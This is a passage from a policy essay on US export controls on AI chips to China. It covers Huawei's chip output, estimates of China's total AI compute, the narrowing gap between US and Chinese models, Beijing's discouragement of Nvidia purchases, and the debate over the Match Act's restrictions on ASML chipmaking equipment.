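In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire treats these difficulties as proof that controls work. He is a former official and wrote the article in December 2025 to oppose the H200 approvals. He calculated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is close to his.

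Leaks in the controls account for much of what Huawei has achieved. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly 3 million processors for Huawei's chips in 2023 and 2024, despite rules intended to prevent this. If the controls had worked properly, Chinese factories would have had to make those processors.

### China's total computing power

Domestic production supplies only part of the AI chips that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk added up four sources, counting both chips in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

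| Source | Median, in H100e | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models also arrived at about 2.8 million. Foreign chips supply about two-thirds of the total, and American rules hardly restricted the largest single source until November 2026.

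The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold worldwide. Other estimates of China's share are lower, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a study of customs and production records, which found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a US lead of about seven to one by location.

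America's lead in company-owned chips is growing. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put China's projected ownership for 2026 at less than 5 per cent of America's.

The difference is also visible in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026, 7 per cent as much as the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.25 per chip in an H100 server. Using Chinese chips therefore adds to the electricity bill, though China can bear this better than most countries because it has plenty of power.

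### A small gap between models

In many tests, Chinese AI models are not far behind American ones, even though Chinese developers have much less computing power. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, cited by the website *US vs China*, put the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The gap is wider on some harder tasks, such as the cyberattacks on which British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, but even there the best open models were only months behind.

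Chatham House takes results like these as evidence that chips are no longer a lasting bottleneck. Chinese developers have made their models more efficient and learned to get more out of their hardware. Chatham House argues that DeepSeek's models succeeded because of better memory management and synthetic training data rather than the best chips.

This is a good argument against expecting controls to deny China capable AI, but a less convincing one for thinking that computing power no longer matters. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's fast H800s, and McGuire notes that the company has repeatedly called computing power its main constraint. American developers can also adopt efficient methods once someone publishes them and apply them on many more chips, so having more computing power remains an advantage even when a given ability requires less of it.

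A few thousand chips may be enough to train a model that follows the leading ones, but serving it to hundreds of millions of people takes many more. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips may be one reason, although Chinese customers also pay less for software.

American controls have kept China short of computing power and raised the price of what it has, but on the available evidence they have not kept it from having advanced AI. The delay to its best models looks more like months than years. How much of that delay the controls caused is unclear, since Chinese developers started behind.

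### Did controls hasten self-sufficiency?

Opponents of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a market it could not have won in open competition. Nvidia once had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by May 2025 its chief executive put its share at 50 per cent. Customers who switch to Huawei help fund its next chip, and engineers who adapt programs to its software make later switches easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

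Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Beijing set up a large national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness. The first American controls on AI chips came five years later. Even if China had continued to depend on Nvidia, its government would have had a strong reason to support Huawei, as it has supported Chinese makers of aircraft and cars.

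Both sides have a point, because controls on chips and controls on equipment affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while a ban on memory and lithography machines limits how many Huawei can make. The limit on supply matters more at present, because Huawei can probably sell nearly every chip it makes. Letting more Nvidia chips into China would therefore do little to reduce Huawei's sales this year. It could reduce Huawei's prices and profits, and would give Chinese engineers less reason to put up with its weaker software.

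The controls have therefore probably sped up customers' switch to Chinese chips but had much less effect on how fast the factories improve. If Chinese toolmakers produce a good EUV machine in the 2030s, the chips made with it will already have customers and software.

### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases that the United States would allow. Nvidia sold no H20s in China between May and July 2025, but Chinese pressure cannot fully explain this because the American ban covered most of that period. In the next quarter, American policy allowed sales again, but Chinese officials questioned companies about their orders and urged them to buy domestic chips. Nvidia's H20 sales that quarter were only about $50 million.

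McGuire thought in December 2025 that Beijing was "almost certainly" using its refusal as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. President Trump had just agreed to allow the H200, which fits that explanation, but Beijing's later restrictions on H200 orders fit it less well. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it is at least as likely to be protecting Huawei's market.

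The protection has a large drawback. The nearly 880,000 chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved for China by May 2026 would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

### Chipmaking equipment and the Match Act

The gap between the two countries' chips depends heavily on equipment controls, which are also where the allies disagree most. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. Chinese companies bought DUV machines instead. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts these purchases at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, and says that more than 300 of the machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories. The Netherlands requires licences for only certain advanced DUV models.

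The allies' rules on servicing also differ. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Chipmaking machines need frequent repairs, parts and software updates, so servicing gives a supplier continuing influence that a rifle manufacturer rarely has.

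A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Match Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would ban exports of certain DUV machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies for restrictions. ChinaTalk notes that writing existing controls into law would also prevent a president from relaxing them without Congress.

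*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version of the bill that first gives the administration 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade allies to adopt comparable rules. If that fails and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department must itself restrict the foreign equipment. BIS could do this by claiming jurisdiction over machines that contain American technology, as it does for Taiwanese chips.

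As of early December the Match Act was in the same unpassed defence package as the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. If the president signs the bill in December and the final text keeps the Senate timetable, the first deadline for allies will fall in May 2027 and the extended one in August.

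On a visit to Beijing in November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China has also adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to choose which country's law to violate.

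ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors. Critics of the bill add that Chinese companies could take apart the machines they already own and copy them. Copying a lithography machine is extremely difficult because it relies on specialised lenses, lasers and software from many suppliers. Chinese companies already have a reason to try, but a ban on servicing would make the effort more urgent, since a factory that cannot get spare parts has to make its own.

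Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, expects China to push ASML out of the Chinese market eventually in any case. If he is right, continued sales would earn ASML a few more years of revenue while helping Chinese factories make more AI chips.

The United States can threaten ASML because ASML's machines contain American parts. If it often uses this power against allies, European and Japanese toolmakers will have a reason to design machines without those parts, as satellite makers did with "ITAR-free" products. This would take many years for ASML's most advanced machines, the EUV machines, because an American subsidiary of ASML makes their light source.
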